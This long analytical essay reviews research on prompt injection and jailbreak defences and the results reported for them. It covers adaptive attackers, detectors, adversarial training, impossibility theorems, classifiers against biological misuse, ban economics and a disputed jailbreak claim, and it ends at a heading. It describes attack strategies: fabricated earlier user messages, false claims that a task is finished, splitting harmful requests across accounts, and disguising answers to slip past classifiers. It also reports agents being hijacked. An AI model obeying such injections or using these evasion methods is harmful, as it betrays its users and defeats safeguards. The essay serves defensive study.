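The results support both halves of his view. By the rule of three, 6,000 failures imply a success rate below about 0.05%, but only for emails like the ones people sent. The participants averaged three emails each. Against the same model in the graphical test, a trained attacker's injections succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt. Email may be easier to defend than a screen, and the volunteers were probably less skilled than the attacker in the graphical test. Either way, the challenge is weak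 evidence of how Opus 4.6 would do elsewhere. The prompt also named the file of secrets to protect, whereas a company can seldom list in advance everything a thief might want.

OpenAI's statement is compatible with the 2026 results. The results measure the average case, which training has improved a great deal in a short time, whereas "fully solved" would mean a worst-case guarantee. A low average may be enough for an agent that drafts replies for its owner to check. But for an agent that can transfer money, a single new injection could be expensive, and the decline from 3.77% to 0.21% doesn't show whether someone has already found one.

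### When a larger set of attacks makes a weaker defence

Developers train agents to resist injections partly by generating attacks automatically and training the model on those that worked. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra this way. In November 2026, He and colleagues found that training on more successful attacks does not necessarily produce a stronger defence.

The researchers compared two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, each of which trains one language model to write injections that hijack another. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained copies of the model on each collection and tested them against three kinds of attack that were in neither collection. One used fixed text that imitates the markers separating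 the parts of a chat. The other two rewrote their injections in response to what the agent did, for up to about 250 attempts per task.

The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. In the reinforcement-learning rows, the model practised the tasks itself and was rewarded for finishing the user's job without obeying the injection. In the imitation rows, it copied recorded examples of correct behaviour.

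| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |

Agents trained on PISmith's larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack than those trained on the smaller collection in three of the four comparisons. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, summed this up as agents becoming easier to hijack after training on more attacks, but these agents were not easier to hijack than untrained ones. Zorz notes that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained Qwen model. Even the worst of the retrained Qwen models therefore resisted attacks on 21 tasks where the untrained model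 had failed.

The finding also rests mainly on the first row, since the other differences are only one or two tasks. For Llama, the two collections were nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 injections), so those rows hardly test whether a larger collection is worse. For Qwen, PISmith's collection was much larger, and it produced a worse defence with one training method and a slightly better one with the other. The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection does not guarantee a stronger defence, but much weaker evidence that it tends to produce a worse one.

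He and colleagues attribute the result to repetition. Once an attacking model discovers a successful trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns the same reward for reusing that trick as for finding a new one. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these measure only differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that the attacking model could satisfy them by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such injections may learn to resist one trick thoroughly but remain vulnerable to others.

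To check this, the researchers had a language model describe how each injection worked and grouped the descriptions into a small set of basic strategies. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far could explain attacks from outside the collection. For Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two rounds. This supports the idea that both tools stopped finding new strategies early. Because it happened with both, it does not fully explain why one collection gave a better defence than the other.

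OpenAI's figures are consistent with a similar effect. The failure rate fell by a factor of 18 on its own automated test, which comes from the same attack programme it uses in training. On Gray Swan's benchmark, built from outsiders' attacks, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell by a factor of about three. The measures differ too much for a firm conclusion, because repeated attempts tend to narrow the gap between a strong model and a weak one. Even so, a customer should give more weight to the results from outsiders' attacks.

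Training can also make an agent safer by making it less able to complete tasks. With no attack present, Llama completed 40% of a set of ordinary tasks before training and 15% or 16% after training by imitation. Some of its resistance to hijacking may therefore reflect how seldom it finished any task. Reinforcement learning reduced the completion rate less, but Llama still completed no more than 30%.

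The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, gives the attacking model an extra reward for a successful injection that uses a strategy not yet in the collection. It then trains the agent to consider, before each action, whether that action serves the user's request. Qwen trained this way completed 65% of the ordinary tasks, up from 62% before. According to Zorz, fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models. Attackers who could revise their injections about 250 times still hijacked up to four of the 40 tasks.

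## Published defences tested by attackers who adapt

Most published defences do far worse than PIPETTE when the attacker can adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attack success rates for most of them were originally reported as near zero, but in the re-test they were above 90% for most of the twelve.

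### What the defences do

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks or encodes the untrusted content so that the model can recognise it and ignore any instructions in it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content to keep the model on that task. RPO adds text tuned by automated search to block jailbreaks.

Another three defences (circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks. Four more (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are classifiers meant to detect malicious text.

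The last two defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it is probably following instructions in the text. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent tries to take the same action in both runs, the content probably prompted that action, not the user.

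### How the attackers adapt

Random resampling, the simplest attack, learns nothing from one attempt to the next. Nasr and colleagues instead used attacks that propose some text, score how close it came to working, keep the best versions and revise them. They did this in four ways:

- Gradient attacks use a model's internal calculations to choose which words to change. The researchers found these unreliable for text and tried them only on RPO.
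- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model, which gets five tries per session and improves over many sessions.
- Search has one language model rewrite the most promising injections while another scores the results, for up to 800 queries per scenario.
- More than 500 people entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission, then edit their text and try again.

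The researchers assumed that attackers know how the defence works, which is the usual assumption in computer security. Against detectors, the search attack also used the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. Keeping MELON's design secret gave only modest protection, at least on Llama 3.3 70B. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% with information about its design.

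### Results against fixed and adaptive attacks

The table shows results on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
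| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time with no added defence. Even a defence that did nothing would therefore have got a perfect score on the standard test when added to this model.

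PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but with it switched on, the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. The median successful attack search took 46 queries, compared with 13 on the undefended model, which is still very few for an automated attack.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. The Gemini results support this better than the GPT-5 Mini results, where Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since the search varied a lot between runs and was run only once per scenario. The researchers expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

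The training-based defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2%, but the search attack raised it to 96%. StruQ failed in every case tested. Circuit breakers had stopped the random best-of-N attack on about half of requests, but the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 100% of requests from the same collection.

People did better than the automated search. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both attacked, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. The most successful person who tried all 29 had a 75% success rate. Most submissions failed, and only about 0.2% worked in one challenge against GPT-5 Mini, but enough people tried that some succeeded.

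### Why a fixed test set measures the wrong quantity

A fixed test measures the average success rate of attacks written before the defence existed. A developer can lower that average by training on those attacks or similar ones. An adaptive attacker sees the defence before writing an attack. A detector that blocks 990 of 1,000 known injections would keep that score even if an attacker found a new wording that got past it every time.

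Fixed tests are still useful for ruling out defences that fail even against old attacks. They also give some evidence of how well a defence works against attackers who only copy published methods, and Nasr and colleagues think detectors are worth having against such attackers.

A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence is robust, because the attack itself may have been poor. *RAISED* (2026) tested several defended models with PISmith, an attack that learns from its successes, but in most cases PISmith never had a success to learn from. The paper does not count these failures as evidence of robustness, and claims only that its defence resists attacks written without reference to that defence.

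### Whether later defences have held

Later tests have mostly shown the same pattern, though the size of the gap varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared existing defences on two small open models. On one of them, the average success rate of the strongest attack rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had looked among the best defences on the fixed test. These rates are well below those Nasr and colleagues achieved, so an adaptive success rate depends on the attacker as well as the defence.

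In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret with their default safety settings on. The email assistant that 2,000 people failed to break used a different model and had a much less demanding test.

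One defence, ordinary application code that checked each reply before the user saw it, survived 15,000 attacks without a leak. Code can check for secrets because the developer knows exactly which ones must not get out, but it could not check in the same way for bad advice to a suicidal user. The 15,000 failed attacks also do not prove that no attacker could disguise a secret well enough to pass the check.

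The most recent test used the strongest attackers. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) set 16 copies of a model to work on each injection. The copies shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Each of the 100 scenarios gave the agent an ordinary task, such as booking a tutor, and the attackers had to make it perform an unrelated action, such as recording someone's blood pressure. An attack succeeded only if the agent got the action's details almost exactly right.

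| Model attacked (attacker: Gemini 4 Argon) | Success within 150 attempts | Success within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |

Three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, all reached 99% within 320 attempts.

None of the three Flash models, when used as attackers, broke Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 attempts. A developer who had only those attackers would have measured an attack success rate of 0%. Attacks from Gray Swan's public competition also succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models, so a model can look almost perfect on human-written attacks and still fail against a better attacker.

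These percentages probably overstate the danger to a customer. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions so that a model couldn't do well just by recognising a theft, but a model that will record a stranger's blood pressure might still refuse to email a password. They also switched off the safeguards outside the Gemini models.

There is also evidence of progress. Against Gemini 3.6 Flash with its usual defences, the new attack succeeded within 25 queries in six of the 80 AgentDojo scenarios that Nasr and colleagues had used. A year earlier, the search attack had succeeded in all 80 against the undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of them within about 13 queries. The attackers and safeguards differ, but the newer system is clearly harder to hijack.

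The attackers also succeeded more often when they could reuse strategies that had worked. Starting without any known strategies, Gemini 4 Argon broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios within 150 attempts. When it could save each successful strategy for later scenarios, it broke the model in 95%. Formulas that treat each target separately, such as the power laws for best-of-N attacks, do not account for this effect.

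### The precedents: image classifiers and Redwood's story filter

Published defences for image classifiers had already failed similar tests. In the 2010s researchers discovered adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. Others published defences, but Nasr and colleagues recount that variants of simple known attacks regularly broke them. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting such pictures. Training on a fixed collection of altered pictures also failed. Generating fresh attacks against the current model throughout training did help, but only against the kinds of change used in those attacks.

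Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tried to get much further with text. Christiano had proposed the project, which tested his idea of adversarial training on a deliberately simple task. One model added a sentence to a short story, and a classifier had to block any sentence in which a character got hurt. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, trained the classifier on about 166,000 story snippets. They then paid contractors to write passages describing injuries that the classifier would miss, added these to the training data and repeated the process. Later contractors had a tool that showed which words influenced the classifier most and suggested replacements.

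The researchers set the filter to block any continuation that the classifier rated more than about 0.18% likely to contain an injury. This blocked roughly a quarter of harmless continuations, but readers found the remaining text about as good as unfiltered text. On 100,033 ordinary snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury, the final classifier and the one from before adversarial training each missed two, so the test was too small to show any improvement on ordinary text.

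Adversarial training roughly doubled the average time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. Half an hour is still very little protection if one failure is a catastrophe. The contractors only had to bring the classifier's rating below 5%, which was easier than passing the real filter. But after publication, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a blatantly violent passage that the classifier rated 0.10%, low enough to pass even the strict filter.

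The team later wrote that it had fallen well short of its goal and that its first announcement had been too positive. It suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style, which would make it better against those contractors without making it safer in general. The team did not conclude that the method can't work. The classifier was small, most of the contractors' examples were borderline cases, and the team had rarely retrained the classifier while collecting them.

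### What a worst-case guarantee looks like

For image classifiers, a technique called randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that covers attacks nobody has tried. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of a picture and add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Have the classifier label every copy, and take the most common label as the answer.
3. Estimate a share *p*, above one half, of noisy copies that the winning label is sure to receive.

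No change to the original picture can then alter the answer if the size of the change is less than

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. The guarantee holds because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the winning label keeps its majority until the picture has moved by at least *R*. Only *p* is estimated statistically, and using more noisy copies can make an error in that estimate as unlikely as the user wants.

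With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, for pixel values between 0 and 1, *R* is about 1.16. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the certificate then covers a change of about 0.003 to every value, which nobody would see. But it doesn't cover a white sticker of 10 by 10 pixels on a black background, which changes 300 values by 1 each, for a size of about 17. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a picture the classifier labels wrongly will have a certified wrong label.

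Even a guarantee with a small radius is useful for images, because a photograph of a cat still looks like a cat after a tiny change to its pixels. Text has no comparable measure of distance. Adding the single word "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, and a paraphrase may keep the meaning even if it changes every word. A guarantee against any three word changes would therefore cover the added "not", where the answer ought to change, but miss the full paraphrase.

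A developer could instead measure distance with a model that places texts of similar meaning close together. But that model is also learned and makes errors, so an attacker could look for a harmful text that it places close to a harmless one.

Attackers of language models also don't have to stay close to an original text. Someone planting an injection in a web page can write the whole page. Most research on image attacks limits the attacker to small changes, but Ziegler and colleagues let attackers use any story, which is closer to what a deployed chatbot faces.

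### What the impossibility theorems prove

The published theorems on whether a general guarantee is possible for text support narrower claims than Bruce Schneier's. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), he wrote that preventing prompt injection is known to be "impossible in the general case".

The best-known one concerns jailbreaks. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, score each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved writer and a well-behaved one:

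*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

Here α is the initial weight of the bad writer, which safety training makes small. The theorem needs two assumptions. The bad writer's average score must stay at or below some negative number γ after every possible prompt. The two writers must also remain distinguishable, so that each further sentence by the bad writer favours it over the good one by more than β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For any small ε, there is then a prompt of

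(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the model's average score is below γ + ε. The prompt consists of text that the bad writer would be likely to produce. Each sentence is evidence that the bad writer is at work, and it multiplies the odds by roughly *e*^β, so the model soon continues in the same manner.

If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, an attacker needs only five sentences. These values are plausible given the researchers' estimates for Llama models. If better training makes α a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only about 1.4 more sentences. A protective system prompt also lengthens the attack, roughly in proportion to the prompt's length, but doesn't prevent it.

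Wolf and colleagues summarise their result as applying to any behaviour that a model has a non-zero probability of showing, but the theorem also assumes that the model contains a component that persistently behaves badly. A model that produced a harmful sentence once in a million, at random, whatever came before, would have no such component, and no prompt could raise that rate. Whether real models contain one is an empirical question. The researchers could not extract one, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and used its sentences as prompts. These made the ordinary version behave badly within a few sentences, which is evidence for the mechanism in that model.

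The theorem also has little bearing on prompt injection, which Kurakin and colleagues call a fundamentally different problem from jailbreaking. It scores a sentence as good or bad in itself. Sending an email with a contract attached may be what the user wanted or a theft, depending on who asked for it, and a score for the sentence can't distinguish the two. The theorem doesn't cover software outside the model either, and it covers a new architecture that keeps instructions separate from data only if someone shows that the architecture satisfies the same assumptions.

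*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) addresses prompt injection, but only for defences that rewrite each prompt before the model sees it. Suppose such a rewriter leaves all safe prompts unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly. A prompt exactly on the boundary of the safe region has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it, so the rewriter must leave it unchanged too, and therefore can't make every prompt strictly safe. The proof doesn't cover filters that can reject prompts.

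*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the argument that best fits agents. An assistant receives an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. In one case this is true, and in another an attacker has made it up. If the assistant can't check, the two cases look identical to it, so it must pay with the same probability *q* in both. The attack then succeeds with probability *q* and the assistant wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *q*, so training can't make both probabilities small.

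Their experiment suggests that current models are often in this position. They told an email assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to only summarise messages, although it could also send them. Plain emails claiming authority made it send a message in under 1% of cases. An attacker that revised its emails up to 45 times per scenario succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, most often by inventing an earlier message from the user. Without further changes, the same emails worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4.

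Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof does not show that indistinguishable cases always exist. Whether they do depends on what the agent can verify. The agent could tell the true approval from the false one by checking for a digital signature from the head of department, or by asking the user. In their experiment, an assistant with no access to the send function could not have sent anything, however convincing the email.

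## Classifiers against biological-weapons misuse

A developer can't stop a chatbot from helping with a biological weapon by removing a function, because the harm comes from the text it writes, and all it does is write text. No software rule can identify the dangerous text. A paragraph on growing a virus may be useful to both a vaccine researcher and a terrorist, and whether it is dangerous may depend on a few details or on what the reader already knows. Every filter a developer can use is therefore probabilistic, even though one successful misuse could contribute to a great many deaths.

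Models already help non-experts substantially. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading models as for those who had only the internet. A protocol is still far from a weapon, which also takes materials, laboratory skill and time. An attacker would probably need many correct answers over weeks or months, and filters are designed on that assumption.

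### How the filters work

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the filter that Anthropic developed for this purpose. It starts from a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the model may and may not discuss. Explaining school chemistry is allowed, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is not. The researchers turn the list into a filter in four steps:

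1. A model without safety training writes questions and answers for every category, both allowed and forbidden.
2. Other programs multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents further attacks.
4. The researchers train two classifiers on all of this, along with a large stock of harmless conversations.

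One classifier reads the user's message. The other reads the reply as the model writes it, scores after each piece of text how likely the finished reply is to be harmful, and stops the reply if the score passes a threshold. The allowed categories matter as much as the forbidden ones because the classifiers learn from them what not to block. If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list of categories and generate new training data.

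### The trials of 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports met the standard, although nine described methods that got answers to more than six questions.

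The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of traffic on claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have released it. One report also seemed at first to be a winner because an error in the surrounding software had let the model write up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had signalled a stop.

A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, was much less disruptive. In an automated test by Anthropic with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. This is a large drop, but Anthropic measured it on a fixed set of attacks, not against people who could adapt. Refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

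Anthropic then gave the public a week to try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline, and paid the four $55,000 in total.

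The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, and says that in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as they appeared. However, the 3,700 hours were all participants' combined effort, and the winner needed less than a week.

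### The 2026 version

Further testing found two weaknesses in the original design, both caused by judging the question and the answer separately. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the question. These tricks also made the model less competent. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. Because the loss varied so much, attackers can probably find methods that reduce the model's competence less.

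Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair of classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so they put a cheap first stage in front of it. In the final system the first stage is a probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already produced inside itself while writing. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic on to the full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

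final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Only about one in 110 exchanges that reach the second stage ends in a refusal. The table compares the four systems that paid testers attacked. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got the system to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Testers' queries | Running cost, relative to the first system | Real traffic refused |
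|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe (final) | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in extra computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1%, down from 23.7%. The post also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 study to 0.05%, but the drop is about a third when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design.

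The gain in robustness is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The questions and prizes also differed between systems. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. They had found none in the two-stage system either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

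### What a ban adds to the price

None of these filters comes near a worst-case guarantee. If such a filter is adequate, it is because each attempt takes the attacker a lot of money or effort, much of it because of what happens after a failure. Someone attacking a chatbot with no other safeguards can fail 10,000 times and lose only the fees. If failures can get the account closed, the attacker also has to keep finding new accounts.

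Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and a failed attempt gets the account banned with probability *q*. Let *S* be the chance of succeeding before a ban. Either the first attempt works, or it fails without a ban and the attacker is back at the start:

*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*S*

which gives

*S* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

With *p* = 0.1% and *q* = 10%, *S* is about 1%. An attacker with one account, who could otherwise have kept trying until something worked, now fails 99 times in 100. With 100 fresh accounts, the chance of success rises to about 63%, assuming attempts are independent. The ban limits each account to about ten attempts but doesn't make any single attempt less likely to work, so the attacker needs about 100 accounts to make the 1,000 attempts that one success takes on average.

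| *p* | *q* | Success with one account | Success with 100 accounts | Average number of accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | over 99.9% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 63% | 101 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% | 18% | 501 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 1,001 |

Better filters and quicker bans therefore have about the same effect. Dividing *p* by ten or multiplying *q* by ten makes the attacker use roughly ten times as many accounts. How hard that is depends on what opening an account requires. If it takes an email address and $20, 101 accounts cost about $2,000. If each account needs a different person's identity documents, the attacker has to commit 100 frauds, any of which might lead to a police investigation.

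The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports that an automated method found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's classifiers in about 660,000 queries, for roughly $330. The method had taken months to develop, and the institute ran it from accounts that were exempt from bans. If one query in 100 had led to a ban, the attack would have used up about 6,600 accounts, and the $330 would have been a trivial part of the total cost. The institute therefore advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across many exchanges instead of judging each one alone.

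### Where the model can go wrong

The figure for *q* assumes that the developer notices failures. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that an attacker can split a harmful project into questions that each look harmless and rotate between accounts so that no single account looks suspicious. It suggests stronger identity or payment checks, which make it harder to keep replacing accounts.

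Developers can't ban everyone the filter flags. On a service with 100 million exchanges a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 50,000 refusals, nearly all of them presumably of innocent people. Banning a tenth of those people would close 5,000 accounts a day. Waiting for several flags before acting spares most of these users, but it also gives attackers a few attempts on each account before a ban.

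The model also treats *p* as fixed, although an attacker can raise it by practising in private on an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, and trying as many wordings as they like. If practice raised *p* from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of success with one account would rise from 1% to 34%. Wordings that work on one model don't always work on another, and the attacker has no copy of the classifier to practise on. But if the open model is good enough at biology, the attacker doesn't need the protected one.

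The most important assumption is how much an attacker gains from one successful jailbreak. Suppose a project needs answers to 50 questions. If each question took a separate search for a jailbreak, the attacker would use about 5,000 accounts. With a universal jailbreak, the first 100 accounts might be enough for all 50 questions, and if someone publishes the method, the next attacker may need only one account. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the benefit of their filter with a process of many independent steps, where an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers to all of ten steps would be 0.6^10, or 0.6%. That calculation holds only if nobody has a universal jailbreak, which is why Anthropic's bounties pay for those.

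*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could use real measurements in such an argument. The developer measures how much time an attacker would need to get around the safeguards. Testers attack the system without being banned, but each time they would have lost an account, the developer adds the hours it would take to get another one. A second team measures those hours by trying to get past the identity checks.

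Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and asks five questions a day, so getting them from an unguarded model would take 20 days. If getting round the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice has the same chance of success after 80 days as after 20 days without them. Experts then estimate how many would-be attackers would keep going for 80 days, since the remaining risk comes from those who would.

The approach also accounts for the possibility that safeguards fail. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared, and the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit because attackers still had weeks of work left. A developer who could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would have kept the risk below the limit. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and the developer in it is hypothetical. They also say it suits slow projects and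 would be hard to apply to a harm that takes only a few requests. That is a reason to think filters are more defensible against biological weapons than against, say, a request for one working piece of malicious code.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute has tested many companies' safeguards, and by December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Finding one for biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

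Seven hours is not long for someone planning mass murder, but that was an expert's time, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. The time also varied widely by type of request and model. On one system, a universal jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for another type of harmful request. A well-defended closed model took five hours, while an open-weight one took 20 minutes, since anyone who has the files can switch the safeguards off. The difficulty depended on how much work the developer had put into the defences, and more capable models were not noticeably harder to break.

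There are no equally direct timings for biology in 2026. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card, the institute took a few hours to get Claude Mythos 5 to answer single requests for help with hacking, and two days to extend this to longer tasks carried out by an agent.

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues estimated the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Their random search found none for biology on any of the four models, even Grok 4.5, where one for chemical weapons cost about $102. They estimated that one for biology would cost more than $14,200, if one exists. That estimate may be too high, because their automated judge missed about a third of real jailbreaks in biology, more than in any other field, and they tried no adaptive attacks like the institute's. The judge did detect some jailbreaks in biology, since ten of an expert's methods passed on the older Grok 4.3. Their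 formula also leaves out the cost of banned accounts, which makes the estimate lower than it would otherwise be.

### Fable 5 and the disputed jailbreak

A developer can make false alarms less disruptive by giving the user something better than a refusal. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers passed flagged requests about biology and cybersecurity to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. A biology student whose homework set off the filter would still get an answer. This let Anthropic make the filters very cautious, and they diverted roughly 5% of ordinary requests. However, an attacker who can see the switch between models can also learn which wordings the classifier catches.

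Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots on X and claimed to have "liberated" the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It added that a review of recent use had found no sign of anyone bypassing the safeguards to produce seriously dangerous content.

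The two sides were partly talking about different things. Anthropic accepted that users could coax Fable 5 into continuing despite its refusals, which is a jailbreak in the usual sense, but said that nearly all such models share this weakness. It claimed that the separate classifiers had still worked. SecurityWeek does not list explosives or psychological manipulation among the areas where requests go to the older model, so answers on those subjects are little evidence of whether the filter worked.

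Anthropic's account is plausible, and it has some support from FAR.AI's tests a month later, in which all 1,500 fixed attacks on Fable 5 failed. But Anthropic was judging its own product from records that outsiders could not examine, and people searching logs find only the misuse they can recognise. Screenshots could not settle the matter either, because they don't prove which model wrote an answer, and few readers can tell whether a passage of chemistry would help a poisoner.

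### Removing the knowledge or restricting access

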